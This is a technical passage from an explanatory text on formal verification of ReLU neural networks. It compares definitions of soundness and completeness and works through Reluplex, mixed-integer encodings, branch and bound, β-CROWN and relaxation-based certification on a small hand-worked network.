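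Because the chapter's definition of completeness doesn't require termination, a program that runs forever on every instance is complete, since it never returns "unknown" or a wrong "violated". It is also sound, because it never returns "holds". Only the separate termination requirement excludes it. Under the introduction's definition, the program is incomplete, because it never reports that a true property holds. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) also treats failure to terminate as a kind of incompleteness. The other kind is a false alarm, in which a tool reports a correct program as incorrect.

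A procedure that is sound, complete and terminating always gives the right answer. Logicians call this a "decision procedure", and *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the term for its verifier, NeuralSAT. Urban and Miné explain that, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. A tool therefore has to give up full automation, completeness or coverage of all programs. Verifiers for ReLU networks can keep automation and completeness because they handle only a narrow class of programs. NeuralSAT, for example, reduces verification to linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers, for which decision procedures exist.

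These properties also depend on the version of an algorithm. Liu and colleagues report that the original implementation of the verifier DLV is always complete, and sound under an assumption about its search tree. Their simplified implementation is sound but not complete.

The vocabulary of Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. They sort algorithms into three classes by what they can prove:

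- *unsound* algorithms "can only prove some of the false properties are false"
- *incomplete* algorithms "can only prove some of the true properties are true"
- *complete* algorithms "are able to report all correct properties"

Bunel and colleagues' "unsound" class consists of attacks. Suppose an attack returns "not robust" when it finds a counterexample and "unknown" otherwise. It never makes a false statement, and Szász and colleagues would call it sound because it never returns "true". Bunel and colleagues would call it unsound because it cannot prove that any network is robust. Szász and colleagues mention Bunel and colleagues' paper as an example of different terminology.

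Bunel and colleagues also describe complete methods that rely on additional assumptions. One example is Bastani and colleagues' method, which searches a single linear region and can miss failures outside it. This method is complete only if we assume that the rest of the ball doesn't matter.

A table of verdicts against the truth separates the points of agreement from the points of dispute:

| Verdict | Network is robust | Network is not robust |
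|---|---|---|
| "robust" | correct | soundness forbids this |
| "not robust" | completeness forbids this | correct |
| "unknown" | completeness forbids this | definitions differ |
| the verifier never stops | definitions differ | definitions differ |

To be complete under any of the four definitions compared here, a sound verifier must certify every robust instance, given enough time. Szász and colleagues let a complete verifier answer "unknown" on a non-robust instance, whereas Xu and colleagues, Boetius and colleagues and the chapter in Liu and colleagues' survey do not. Under Szász and colleagues' definition, a verifier that never stops violates completeness only if the network is robust. Boetius and colleagues also count a wrong "not robust" answer as a failure of soundness, since it would need a false counterexample.

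### Testing the definitions on trivial verifiers

Some very simple programs have one of the two properties, so neither property guarantees much on its own. In the next table, "certifies all" means completeness as Szász and colleagues define it, and "always decides" means the stricter pair of conditions from the chapter in Liu and colleagues' survey.

| Program | Sound | Complete: certifies all | Complete: always decides |
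|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not robust" | yes | no | no |
| Always answers "unknown" | yes | no | no |
| Always answers "robust" | no | yes | yes |
| Attack that answers "robust" if it finds nothing | no | yes | yes |
| Attack that answers "unknown" if it finds nothing | yes | no | no |
| Exact minimum, with "unknown" if it isn't positive | yes | yes | no |
| Exact minimum, with "not robust" if it isn't positive | yes | yes | yes |
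| Never stops | yes | no | yes |

A program that always answers "not robust" is sound because soundness, in this sense, restricts only the verdict "robust". It would give every network a certified accuracy of zero. It would not meet Boetius and colleagues' definition, which requires genuine counterexamples, because a robust network has none. A program that always answers "robust" is complete because it certifies every robust instance, but its certificates carry no information.

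The program that answers "robust" when its attack finds nothing is a more realistic case, because people sometimes treat a failed attack as evidence of robustness. Szász and colleagues point out that such a program is complete. If the ball contains no adversarial example, the attack cannot find one, so every robust instance gets the right verdict. They add that this holds for a deployed network only if the attack runs on the same implementation. The program isn't sound, because with the fast gradient sign method as its attack, it would wrongly answer "robust" for the hand-worked network at ε = 1.01.

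A better attack would make fewer of these errors, and one that always found an adversarial example when one existed would make none. Li and colleagues observe that such an attack would be a complete verification. Most of the work in building a complete verifier therefore goes into showing that no adversarial example exists when the search finds none.

The scoring rules of the verification competition discourage all of these shortcuts. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", a time-out or a crash, and they deduct 150 for a wrong verdict. A program that always answered "unknown" would score zero, and one that always answered "robust" would score above zero only if more than 15 in every 16 instances were robust. A wrong "robust" and a wrong "not robust" lose the same number of points, although Szász and colleagues would count only the wrong "robust"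 as unsound.

The organisers can apply the penalty only when they know a verdict is wrong. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if a tool wrongly answers "robust" and nobody finds a counterexample, the error goes unnoticed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark based on the SoundnessBench networks in which every instance has a hidden counterexample, so any "robust" verdict is wrong and probably comes from a bug in the verifier. The program that always answers "unknown" would make no errors on this benchmark. The benchmark can show that a tool is unsound but cannot prove that a tool is sound, because soundness is a claim about all instances.

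### False positives and false negatives

Authors often restate soundness and completeness in terms of false positives and false negatives, and the restatements can look contradictory. Li and colleagues count the certification of a robust instance as a true positive, so a sound verifier produces no false positives and a complete one produces no false negatives. *FAME* (2026), which uses verifiers to explain networks' decisions, pairs the terms the same way. Meng and colleagues write the reverse, that soundness prevents false negatives and completeness prevents false positives.

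Both sides describe the same verifiers, but Li and colleagues call a proof of robustness a "positive", while Meng and colleagues use the word for an alarm about a violation. The alarm convention is common in research on ordinary software. For example, *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) defines a true positive as a warning about an actual error, and a false positive as a warning about something that isn't an error or cannot happen.

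| Mistake | If a proof is positive | If an alarm is positive | Property that forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "robust" for a non-robust network | false positive | false negative | soundness |
| "not robust" for a robust network | false negative | false positive | completeness |

Work on particular verifiers also uses the alarm convention. In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), a false positive is a candidate counterexample that arises only because the verifier, Neurify, analyzes a loose approximation of the network. Neurify tests each candidate and, if it is false, tightens the approximation and tries again. Such a candidate doesn't make Neurify unsound, because Neurify has not yet reported that the network is robust.

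The convention can even change within a paper. In their background section, Meng and colleagues use "false negative" for a counterexample that doesn't correspond to the real system's behaviour. Two sections later, they use it for a violation that the verifier missed. In that later section they also call false alarms "false positives", but they follow the other convention in calling correctly accepted inputs "true positives" and correctly detected violations "true negatives".

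Afzal and colleagues use "false positive" in another sense, for an input in the ball whose label does change, but in a way that a person would accept. A verifier that reports such an input is correct about the property it was checking, so the report is consistent with both soundness and completeness. Readers of a verification paper therefore have to find out what counts as a positive there, and whether it is judged against the formal property or a person's opinion.

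### Time limits, loose bounds and the choice of ε

A verifier can be sound and complete and still be too slow to use, because neither property limits its running time. One complete method looks for a counterexample in every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Meng and colleagues note that n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations, so the hand-worked network, with two ReLUs, has four, and a network with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The method is still complete for the larger network, although no computer could check every combination. If a time limit stops the program and it returns "unknown" on a robust instance, the program with that limit is not complete, even though the underlying algorithm is. According to Meng and colleagues, the usual choice is to give up either soundness, completeness or a reasonable running time. Early verifiers tended to be slow, and many later ones were incomplete.

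A sound verifier can also use arbitrarily loose bounds. The margin of the hand-worked network is at least 2 − 4ε, so it is at least 2 − 400ε. A verifier that used the second bound would still be sound, but it could certify only radii below 0.005, while the true radius is 1.

Completeness requires tighter bounds, but as Bunel and colleagues write, a verifier doesn't need to find the exact minimum of the margin to give a yes-or-no answer. Xu and colleagues write that a complete verifier must find the global minimum, yet their own procedure stops as soon as its lower bound rises above zero. The required precision depends on how close the minimum is to zero. At ε = 0.99 the true minimum is 0.02, so a proof needs a lower bound within 0.02 of it. A complete verifier must reach whatever precision an instance requires, but its final bound may still be far from the minimum.

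Finally, soundness and completeness describe whether the verdict is correct for the property that the user wrote down, including the value of ε. A sound and complete verifier will correctly certify the hand-worked network at (0, 0) for ε = 0.25 even if the sensor readings used as inputs can be off by up to 1.2, which is enough to change the network's answer.

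## How does a complete verifier always reach an answer?

A complete verifier can always reach an answer because a ReLU network has only finitely many linear pieces, at most one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Within a piece, the margin is a linear function of the input, and linear inequalities define which inputs belong to the piece. Finding the smallest margin in a piece therefore means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which the simplex method solves in finitely many steps. A verifier that does this for every combination of states and keeps the smallest result finds the exact minimum margin over the ball.

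The hand-worked network has four combinations. At ε = 0.9 around (0, 0), they give these results:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Where this happens | Margin there | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 |
| inactive | active | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.2 |
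| active | active | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 − 2x₁ | 0.2 |

The minimum margin is 0.2, so the network is robust at this radius. The regions overlap along their borders, where a ReLU's input is exactly 0, but both of its states give the same output there.

Only unstable neurons, those whose input can be either positive or negative within the ball, need separate cases. Around (0.7, 0) with ε = 0.2, both ReLUs of the small network receive at least 0.3, so both are stable and one linear program is enough. In general, n unstable neurons give at most 2ⁿ cases, some of which may contain no points in the ball. Around (0.5, 0) with ε = 0.4, either ReLU can be inactive, but both are inactive only where x₁ ≤ 0, which is outside the ball. The linear program for that case therefore has no solution, and the verifier can discard it.

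The argument assumes exact arithmetic, because a rounding error could turn a minimum of zero into a small positive number. It also assumes that the ball can be described by linear inequalities, which is true for ℓ∞ and ℓ1. An ℓ2 ball adds a curved constraint to each case, but the number of cases stays the same.

Practical verifiers keep the finite list of cases as their guarantee but organise the search so that they rarely have to go through it.

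### Repair first, split later

A satisfiability solver finds values that meet a set of constraints or proves that none exist. For robustness, the constraints describe a counterexample, so "satisfiable" means "not robust". A direct encoding gives the solver an either-or statement for each ReLU, and in the worst case the solver works through all 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of the splitting into these cases by extending the simplex method to handle ReLUs directly.

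Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, an input z and an output y, and at first allows y to differ from ReLU(z). It keeps the network's linear equations true at every step while it repairs variables that are outside their bounds and pairs in which y differs from ReLU(z). Each repair may create another violation, which a later step has to fix.

In the small network, a counterexample needs y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2. At ε = 1.1 the search could run like this:

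| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | y₁ | z₂ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with everything at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y₁ so that y₁ + y₂ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise z₁ to match y₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bring x₁ back to its limit of 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Raise y₂ to match z₂ | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every constraint now holds, and (1.1, 0.9) is a counterexample with margin −0.2. The search never had to split a ReLU into cases.

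Repairs can also loop indefinitely. Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits it into an active and an inactive case when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Since the network has finitely many ReLUs, the splitting must end, and the simplex steps also end with suitable rules for choosing variables.

Reluplex also tightens the limits on its variables as it runs, which can determine a ReLU's state without a split. At ε = 0.9, neither y₁ nor y₂ can exceed 1.8. To add up to 2, each must be at least 0.2, so both ReLUs must be active. But then y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 1.8. This contradiction proves robustness without a case split.

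Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the tighter limits to fix all the others. One safety property took 23,940 splits across 42 networks, or about 570 per network, whereas the direct method might need 2³⁰⁰ cases. They also gave eight simpler queries to general-purpose solvers, with a four-hour time limit. Reluplex solved all eight, the optimiser Gurobi solved three, and the best two of four satisfiability solvers solved two each. All eight queries had solutions, so this comparison doesn't measure how well the tools prove that no solution exists.

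### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Another way to organise the cases is to write them as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a variable a that equals 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If l and u are lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input z, the following constraints are equivalent to y = ReLU(z):

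y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

a ∈ {0, 1}

When a = 0, the third line forces y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the fourth line becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z. In the small network at ε = 0.9, both neurons have l = −1.8 and u = 1.8, and the verifier minimises 2 − y₁ − y₂ over x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and two binary variables.

A solver usually begins by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow y to lie anywhere in a triangle whose upper side is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). This relaxation contains every true behaviour of the neuron and some that the neuron cannot produce. If the minimum margin over the relaxation is positive, the solver has a proof of robustness. Otherwise, the solver picks one a and solves two smaller problems, one with that a set to 0 and the other with it set to 1.

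The triangle shrinks as l and u get closer to the true range. If a neuron's input lies between −0.1 and 2, the triangle allows outputs up to about 0.1 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. With the looser limits −2 and 2, it allows outputs up to 1. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the limits affect running time on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, but 4,598 seconds when they replaced each pair of limits with a symmetric pair, as several earlier verifiers had done.

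On average, only 121 of that network's ReLUs were unstable. This allows up to about 3 × 10³⁶ cases, but the solver explored an average of fewer than two nodes in its search tree, and for at least half of the images it explored none. It settled every test image, finding an adversarial example for 4.38% of them and proving the rest robust. Another network with the same architecture but different training had 546 unstable ReLUs on average and took 136 seconds per image. Running time tracked the number of unstable ReLUs more closely than the total number of ReLUs.

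### Branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers are special cases of branch and bound, a general method for minimising a function by splitting its domain. A version for robustness works as follows:

1. Take a region, starting with the whole ball, and compute a lower bound on the margin with a fast incomplete verifier.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the region, because it contains no counterexample.
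3. Otherwise, run the network at a promising point, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If the margin there is zero or negative, stop and return the point as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron, split the region into the part where it is active and the part where it is inactive, and go back to step 1 for each part.

If no regions remain, the network is robust. The search must end because each split leaves fewer unstable neurons. Once a region has none, the margin is linear there, so the lower bound is exact and either step 2 or step 3 settles the region.

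At ε = 0.9, the upper side of the triangle gives ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.9 for both neurons of the small network. Putting this into the margin gives a lower bound of 0.2 − x₁, which can be as low as −0.7. The search then proceeds:

| Region | Lower bound on the margin | Smallest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.2 − x₁ | −0.7 | undecided, split the first neuron |
| First inactive | 1.1 − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) | 0.2 | proved |
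| First active | 1.1 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.7 | undecided, split the second neuron |
| First active, second active | 2 − 2x₁ | 0.2 | proved |
| First active, second inactive | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | proved |

The proof of robustness uses three regions instead of four, because one bound covers both cases in which the first neuron is inactive. In each undecided region, the bound is lowest at points that include (0.9, 0.9). The true margin at (0.9, 0.9) is 0.2, so that point is not a counterexample.

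At ε = 1.1, the bound on the whole square falls to −1.3 along the right-hand edge. The network's margin at (1.1, 1.1), a point on that edge, is −0.2, so the search returns this point as a counterexample without a split.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) gives a more general version that also records an upper bound on the minimum. This version stops when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance of each other.

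A search that uses fast bounds can fail to reach an answer if the bounds ignore the conditions added by splitting. Suppose a margin is 1 + ReLU(x₁) for |x₁| ≤ 1.5, so it is never below 1. Splitting the neuron gives an active case, where x₁ ≥ 0 and the margin is 1 + x₁. A method that ignores the condition x₁ ≥ 0 gets a lower bound of −0.5, which doesn't prove that the margin is positive, and there is no neuron left to split. CROWN, a widely used fast method, ignores such conditions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that CROWN with branching is therefore not complete. Xu and colleagues' earlier verifier used bounds of this kind and needed a slow linear-programming solver to guarantee completeness.

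β-CROWN puts the condition into the bound itself. For x₁ ≥ 0 and any β ≥ 0, subtracting βx₁ can only lower the margin, so 1 + x₁ − βx₁ is a valid lower bound. With β = 1 it equals 1 everywhere, which is the exact answer. The verifier adjusts one such multiplier per split neuron to raise the bound, and it can stop at any time because every non-negative β is safe. If the conditions contradict one another, the bound can grow without limit, which reveals that the region is empty. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these bounds is sound and complete.

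The β-CROWN paper compared its verifier with an older one that solved a linear program for every region. Both used the same rule for choosing splits and had a one-hour limit. On one CIFAR-10 network, the older verifier averaged 1,021 branches and 2,368 seconds per problem, and ran out of time on 36% of the problems. β-CROWN averaged about 510,000 branches and 226 seconds, and ran out of time on 6%. Part of the gain came from graphics processors, which can bound many regions at once but don't speed up ordinary linear-programming solvers in the same way.

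### Splitting neurons or splitting the input

A verifier can also split the ball itself, for example by cutting a box of inputs in half and bounding each half. Smaller boxes give tighter limits on each neuron's input and leave fewer neurons unstable. Tjeng and colleagues suggested combining such splits with their method.

For the small network at ε = 0.9, suppose a verifier always halves the longer side of a box, or the x₁ side if they are equal, and applies the same linear bounds to each piece. It needs nine boxes to prove robustness, compared with three regions when it splits neurons. Halving boxes is less effective at the corners (0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, −0.9). At each corner, one ReLU stays unstable however small the box is, because the line where it switches state runs diagonally into the corner.

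Input splitting can run forever at the same corner. For a square box of side h at the corner (ε, ε), the true minimum is 2 − 2ε and the linear bound is 2 − 2ε − h/2, so the error is h/2. When ε < 1, a box with h < 4(1 − ε) gives a positive bound and the search ends. At ε = 1, the bound is −h/2, which is negative for every box size. If ties count as safe, the ball contains no counterexample either, so the verifier keeps cutting the corner into smaller boxes. Splitting neurons settles this instance with the same three regions as before, because each has a bound of exactly 0.

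This failure can happen only if the minimum margin is exactly zero. If the minimum is positive, the boxes eventually become small enough for the verifier to prove robustness. If it is negative, some box eventually contains only counterexamples, and the verifier finds one by running the network on any point in that box.

The number of inputs is usually a bigger problem. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes. Doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. A verifier doesn't have to split every input, but splitting one input out of thousands usually tightens the bounds very little, so verifiers for image classifiers split neurons instead.

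### Choosing the next split

The order of the splits doesn't affect completeness, as long as the search can eventually split every unstable neuron, but it can greatly affect the running time. If the small network had a third unstable neuron with almost no influence on the margin, splitting it first could leave two nearly identical problems and double the size of the search.

A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) computes the actual bounds after splitting each of the best few candidates, then chooses among them. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries two splits in succession. Because this takes a lot of computation, it does so only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice affects everything below it.

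One method in the verifier Marabou counts how many other neurons become stable in each half of a trial split. If the counts are a and b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1), which favours balanced splits. Stabilising five neurons in each half scores about 2.3, while stabilising nine in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8. A trial split can also prove facts that remain useful whichever neuron the verifier then splits. For example, if a neuron's input is at least 0.1 in one half and at least 0.3 in the other, it is at least 0.1 in the whole region, so the neuron is active throughout.

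The benefit of lookahead varied widely. With BaBSR as the underlying rule, lookahead raised the number of solved instances on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235, a 57% gain and the largest in the study. On several sets of digit classifiers, the number changed by only a few instances and sometimes fell. In α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on β-CROWN, lookahead reduced the time on instances that needed branching by about 15% to 24% on average, but solved only two more of them. Davis and colleagues also report that lookahead increased the time on an easy instance from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds and reduced the time on a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

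A failed proof can also guide the choice of which neuron to split. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, look at the point where the lower bound is lowest. If running the network shows that this point is not a counterexample, the relaxation must be inexact there, and the verifier can measure how much each neuron contributes to the error. At ε = 0.9 in the small network, their formula selects the point (0.9, −0.9). The first ReLU receives 0 there and outputs 0, but the relaxation allows 0.9. The second receives 1.8, where the relaxation is exact. The verifier therefore splits the first neuron, which accounts for the whole difference between the bound of −0.7 and the true margin of 0.2.

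On one CIFAR-10 network, this rule cut the average number of branches from 1,699 with BaBSR to 8. The time fell by much less, from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds, because most instances needed hardly any branching under either rule and a few hard ones dominated the average. On a wider network, the average rose from about 33,500 branches to 52,900, although the new rule needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of instances. FSB used fewer branches than the new rule on all four networks tested, but it took longer on the first one because each of its decisions takes longer to compute.

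Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, save time by making several splits at once. The lower bound usually rises with each split, so their tool, BMiner, uses the rate of increase to estimate how many more splits would make the bound positive. It jumps ahead by that number, then searches back for the largest region it can prove. It queues the alternatives it skipped, so it doesn't lose any cases. On five networks, the better of BMiner's two versions reduced the average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN. BMiner can also overshoot, and the worst slowdown was about 17%. The estimate is imperfect because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes for its linear bounds after each split, and the bound occasionally falls. Ren and colleagues found no such fall in 72% to 99% of the paths in the search trees, depending on the network.

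### Networks with curved activations

The finite-case argument fails for sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped activation functions, because they can't be split into linear pieces. It also fails for attention layers, the main component of language models, because they multiply computed values together and apply exponentials.

On the interval from −1 to 1, the straight line that bounds ReLU from above is 0.5 too high at 0. Splitting the interval at 0 removes this error completely, because ReLU is linear on each side. For t² on the same interval, the line is 1 too high at 0. Splitting at 0 reduces the largest error to 0.25, and halving the pieces again reduces it to 0.0625. Further splits keep reducing the error but never remove it.

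Branch and bound can still work with such functions. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extend it to general networks and to other computations, including a problem in the control of electrical power grids. ReLU has an obvious splitting point at 0, but a sigmoid doesn't, so their method, GenBaB, computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table.

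Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, apply branch and bound to neural networks that control physical systems whose motion follows nonlinear equations. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, can split either a neuron or the range of a physical quantity such as speed, and scores both kinds of split on the same scale. Two older tools that use mixed-integer encodings support only four of the 12 benchmark problems, mainly because most of the other controllers are not ReLU networks. CLIPPER supports all 12 and certified six of the eight whose specifications hold.

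If the bounds become exact as the pieces shrink, these searches have the same guarantee as input splitting. They eventually prove any instance with a positive minimum margin, but they may run forever when the minimum is exactly zero. One remedy is to accept a small tolerance δ. *Verisig* (2018), which verifies systems with sigmoid controllers, uses δ-decidability, which means that the problem becomes decidable once we relax every constraint by δ. For robustness, such a procedure could answer either "robust" or "the margin falls below δ somewhere". In the small network at ε = 0.995, the minimum margin is 0.01, so with δ = 0.05 both answers would be true and the procedure could return either.

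*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that whether an exact procedure exists for sigmoid and tanh networks is equivalent to a question posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function, and his question was still open when the paper was written. *Verisig* shows that verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. For networks with one hidden layer, it proves decidability without the conjecture, under mild assumptions about their weights.

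## What do incomplete verifiers give up?

An incomplete verifier is faster than a complete one but fails to certify some robust inputs. It bounds the margin once over the whole ball, instead of splitting the ball into cases until the bound is exact. Most incomplete verifiers use a relaxation, such as the triangle relaxation that mixed-integer solvers start from. The lowest margin in the relaxation is never above the network's true lowest margin, so a positive value proves robustness. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", because the relaxation's lowest margin may occur at a point the network cannot reach.

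The hand-worked network shows how much each method loses. Its lowest margin within ε of (0, 0) is 2 − 2ε, so its robustness radius there is 1. If a method certifies a smaller radius, the difference is due to the method.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes one lower and one upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a layer's inputs lie between l and u. Let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. The layer's outputs before the ReLU then lie between

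W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

and applying ReLU to both limits gives the limits after it. This takes four matrix-vector products per layer, so it costs about as much as running the network a few times.

For the small network, this is the familiar bound of 2 − 4ε, which comes from using 2ε as the upper limit on each ReLU's output and gives a certified radius of 1/2.

Both limits are correct, but the two ReLUs cannot reach them together, because the first outputs 2ε only at x₂ = ε and the second only at x₂ = −ε. Interval bounds don't account for the inputs that neurons share, and the resulting error tends to grow with every layer.

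### Linear bounds and the triangle

Linear bounds keep some of that information by expressing each neuron's limits as functions of its input. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u,

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1

The verifier works backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU lowers the margin and with its lower line if the ReLU raises it. Doing this for every layer leaves a linear function of the network's inputs, whose minimum over the ball has a simple formula.

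The methods differ in how they set λ. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly, which are mathematically identical, usually set λ to 0 or 1 for each neuron, depending on l and u.

In the small network, the upper line is ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2ε)/2. Putting it into the margin gives

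2 − (x₁ + x₂ + 2ε)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 2ε)/2 = 2 − 2ε − x₁

The x₂ terms cancel, which is not possible with interval bounds. The lowest value is 2 − 3ε, at x₁ = ε, so the certified radius is 2/3. The bound is still loose at (ε, 0), where each ReLU outputs ε but the relaxation's upper line allows both to output 1.5ε at the same time.

The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and finds the lowest margin with a linear program. For the small network it also gives 2 − 3ε, because the ReLUs only lower the margin, so the lower lines don't affect the result. They do affect the result for an expression such as ReLU(z) − z/2 with z between −1 and 1, whose true minimum is 0. A single lower line gives −0.5 with λ = 0 or λ = 1, but 0 with λ = 1/2. The triangle also gives 0. Later verifiers therefore adjust λ to suit each problem.

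Solving the linear program is slow. On larger networks, Weng and colleagues found that the radii from their fast methods were within 35% of those from linear programming, and usually within about 10%, while the methods ran 33 to 14,000 times faster. On small networks, where they could compute the exact radius with Reluplex, the fast methods certified radii that were a third to a half of the exact radius and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

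### Constraints on several neurons

A multi-neuron relaxation limits combinations of outputs. In the small network, the sum of the two ReLU outputs y₁ and y₂ is the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of these exceeds x₁ + ε in the square, so

y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + ε

The triangle allows x₁ + 2ε. The joint constraint gives a margin of at least 2 − 2ε, which is exact, and a certified radius of 1. It works because it accounts for both neurons depending on the same x₁ and x₂. If the verifier knew only that each neuron's input lies between −2ε and 2ε, treating the neurons jointly would not improve on the triangle.

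*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the bounds a different way. It relaxes one neuron at a time, but over all of the neuron's inputs instead of their weighted sum. Since x₁ ≤ ε, the first output is at most x₂ + ε and the second is at most ε − x₂. These limits add up to 2ε, so this method is exact here too. In larger networks, the tightest description of a neuron or a group of neurons can need exponentially many constraints, so practical methods have to select a few useful ones.

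### Semidefinite programs

The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = yz describe a ReLU exactly, since the last one means that y is either 0 or z. A semidefinite program treats each product, such as yz, as a new unknown. It arranges the unknowns in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of actual products is. In effect, the relaxation allows each number to be a vector and each product to be a dot product.

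For the small network, suppose the program limits the inputs by x₁² ≤ ε² and x₂² ≤ ε². In the worst case, x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular vectors of length ε, which is impossible for ordinary numbers. Their sum and difference then both have length √2·ε, whereas with ordinary numbers each has size at most 2ε and one shrinks as the other grows. The two ReLU outputs can add up to (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, so the margin is at least 2 − 2.41ε and the certified radius is about 0.83.

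Semidefinite programs suit ℓ2 balls well. If we replace the square with a disc of radius ε, the triangle certifies a radius of 0.83 and the semidefinite program certifies the true radius of 1. But semidefinite programs are slow. Li and colleagues report that even a specialised solver takes several hours to a day for a network with about a thousand neurons. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) builds some of this tightness into fast linear bounds for ℓ2 balls, and handles networks with 65,000 neurons. It proves that for a network with one neuron and n inputs, and a ball centred at zero, the new bound can be up to √n times tighter than ordinary bound propagation.

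### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change, so that moving a distance d changes it by at most L·d. The verifier computes the margin at x₀ and certifies the ball if

m(x₀) > L·ε

If there are several wrong labels, the verifier repeats the check for each one. A simple way to find L for ℓ2 distance is to multiply the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so the product needs no extra factor for it.

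Both spectral norms in the small network are √2, so L = 2. At (0, 0) the margin is 2 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 1, which equals the true radius. At (−1, 0) the margin is also 2, so the certified radius is again 1, but the true radius is 2. The certificate is loose there because the margin is flat around that input, while L has to cover the steepest slope anywhere.

For ℓ∞, multiplying the matching norms gives L = 4 and a radius of 1/2. We can also use the ℓ2 result, because a square with half-width ε fits inside a disc of radius √2·ε. That certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.71, slightly larger than the one from the triangle relaxation. This conversion is much less useful for images, because with 3,072 inputs it divides the ℓ2 radius by about 55.

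Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the check takes milliseconds per input once the constants are known, so it is practical for entire test sets, including one with 500,000 entries. But the product of norms is usually far too large for an ordinary network, so the check is mainly useful for networks trained to have a small constant.

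### Cost and tightness

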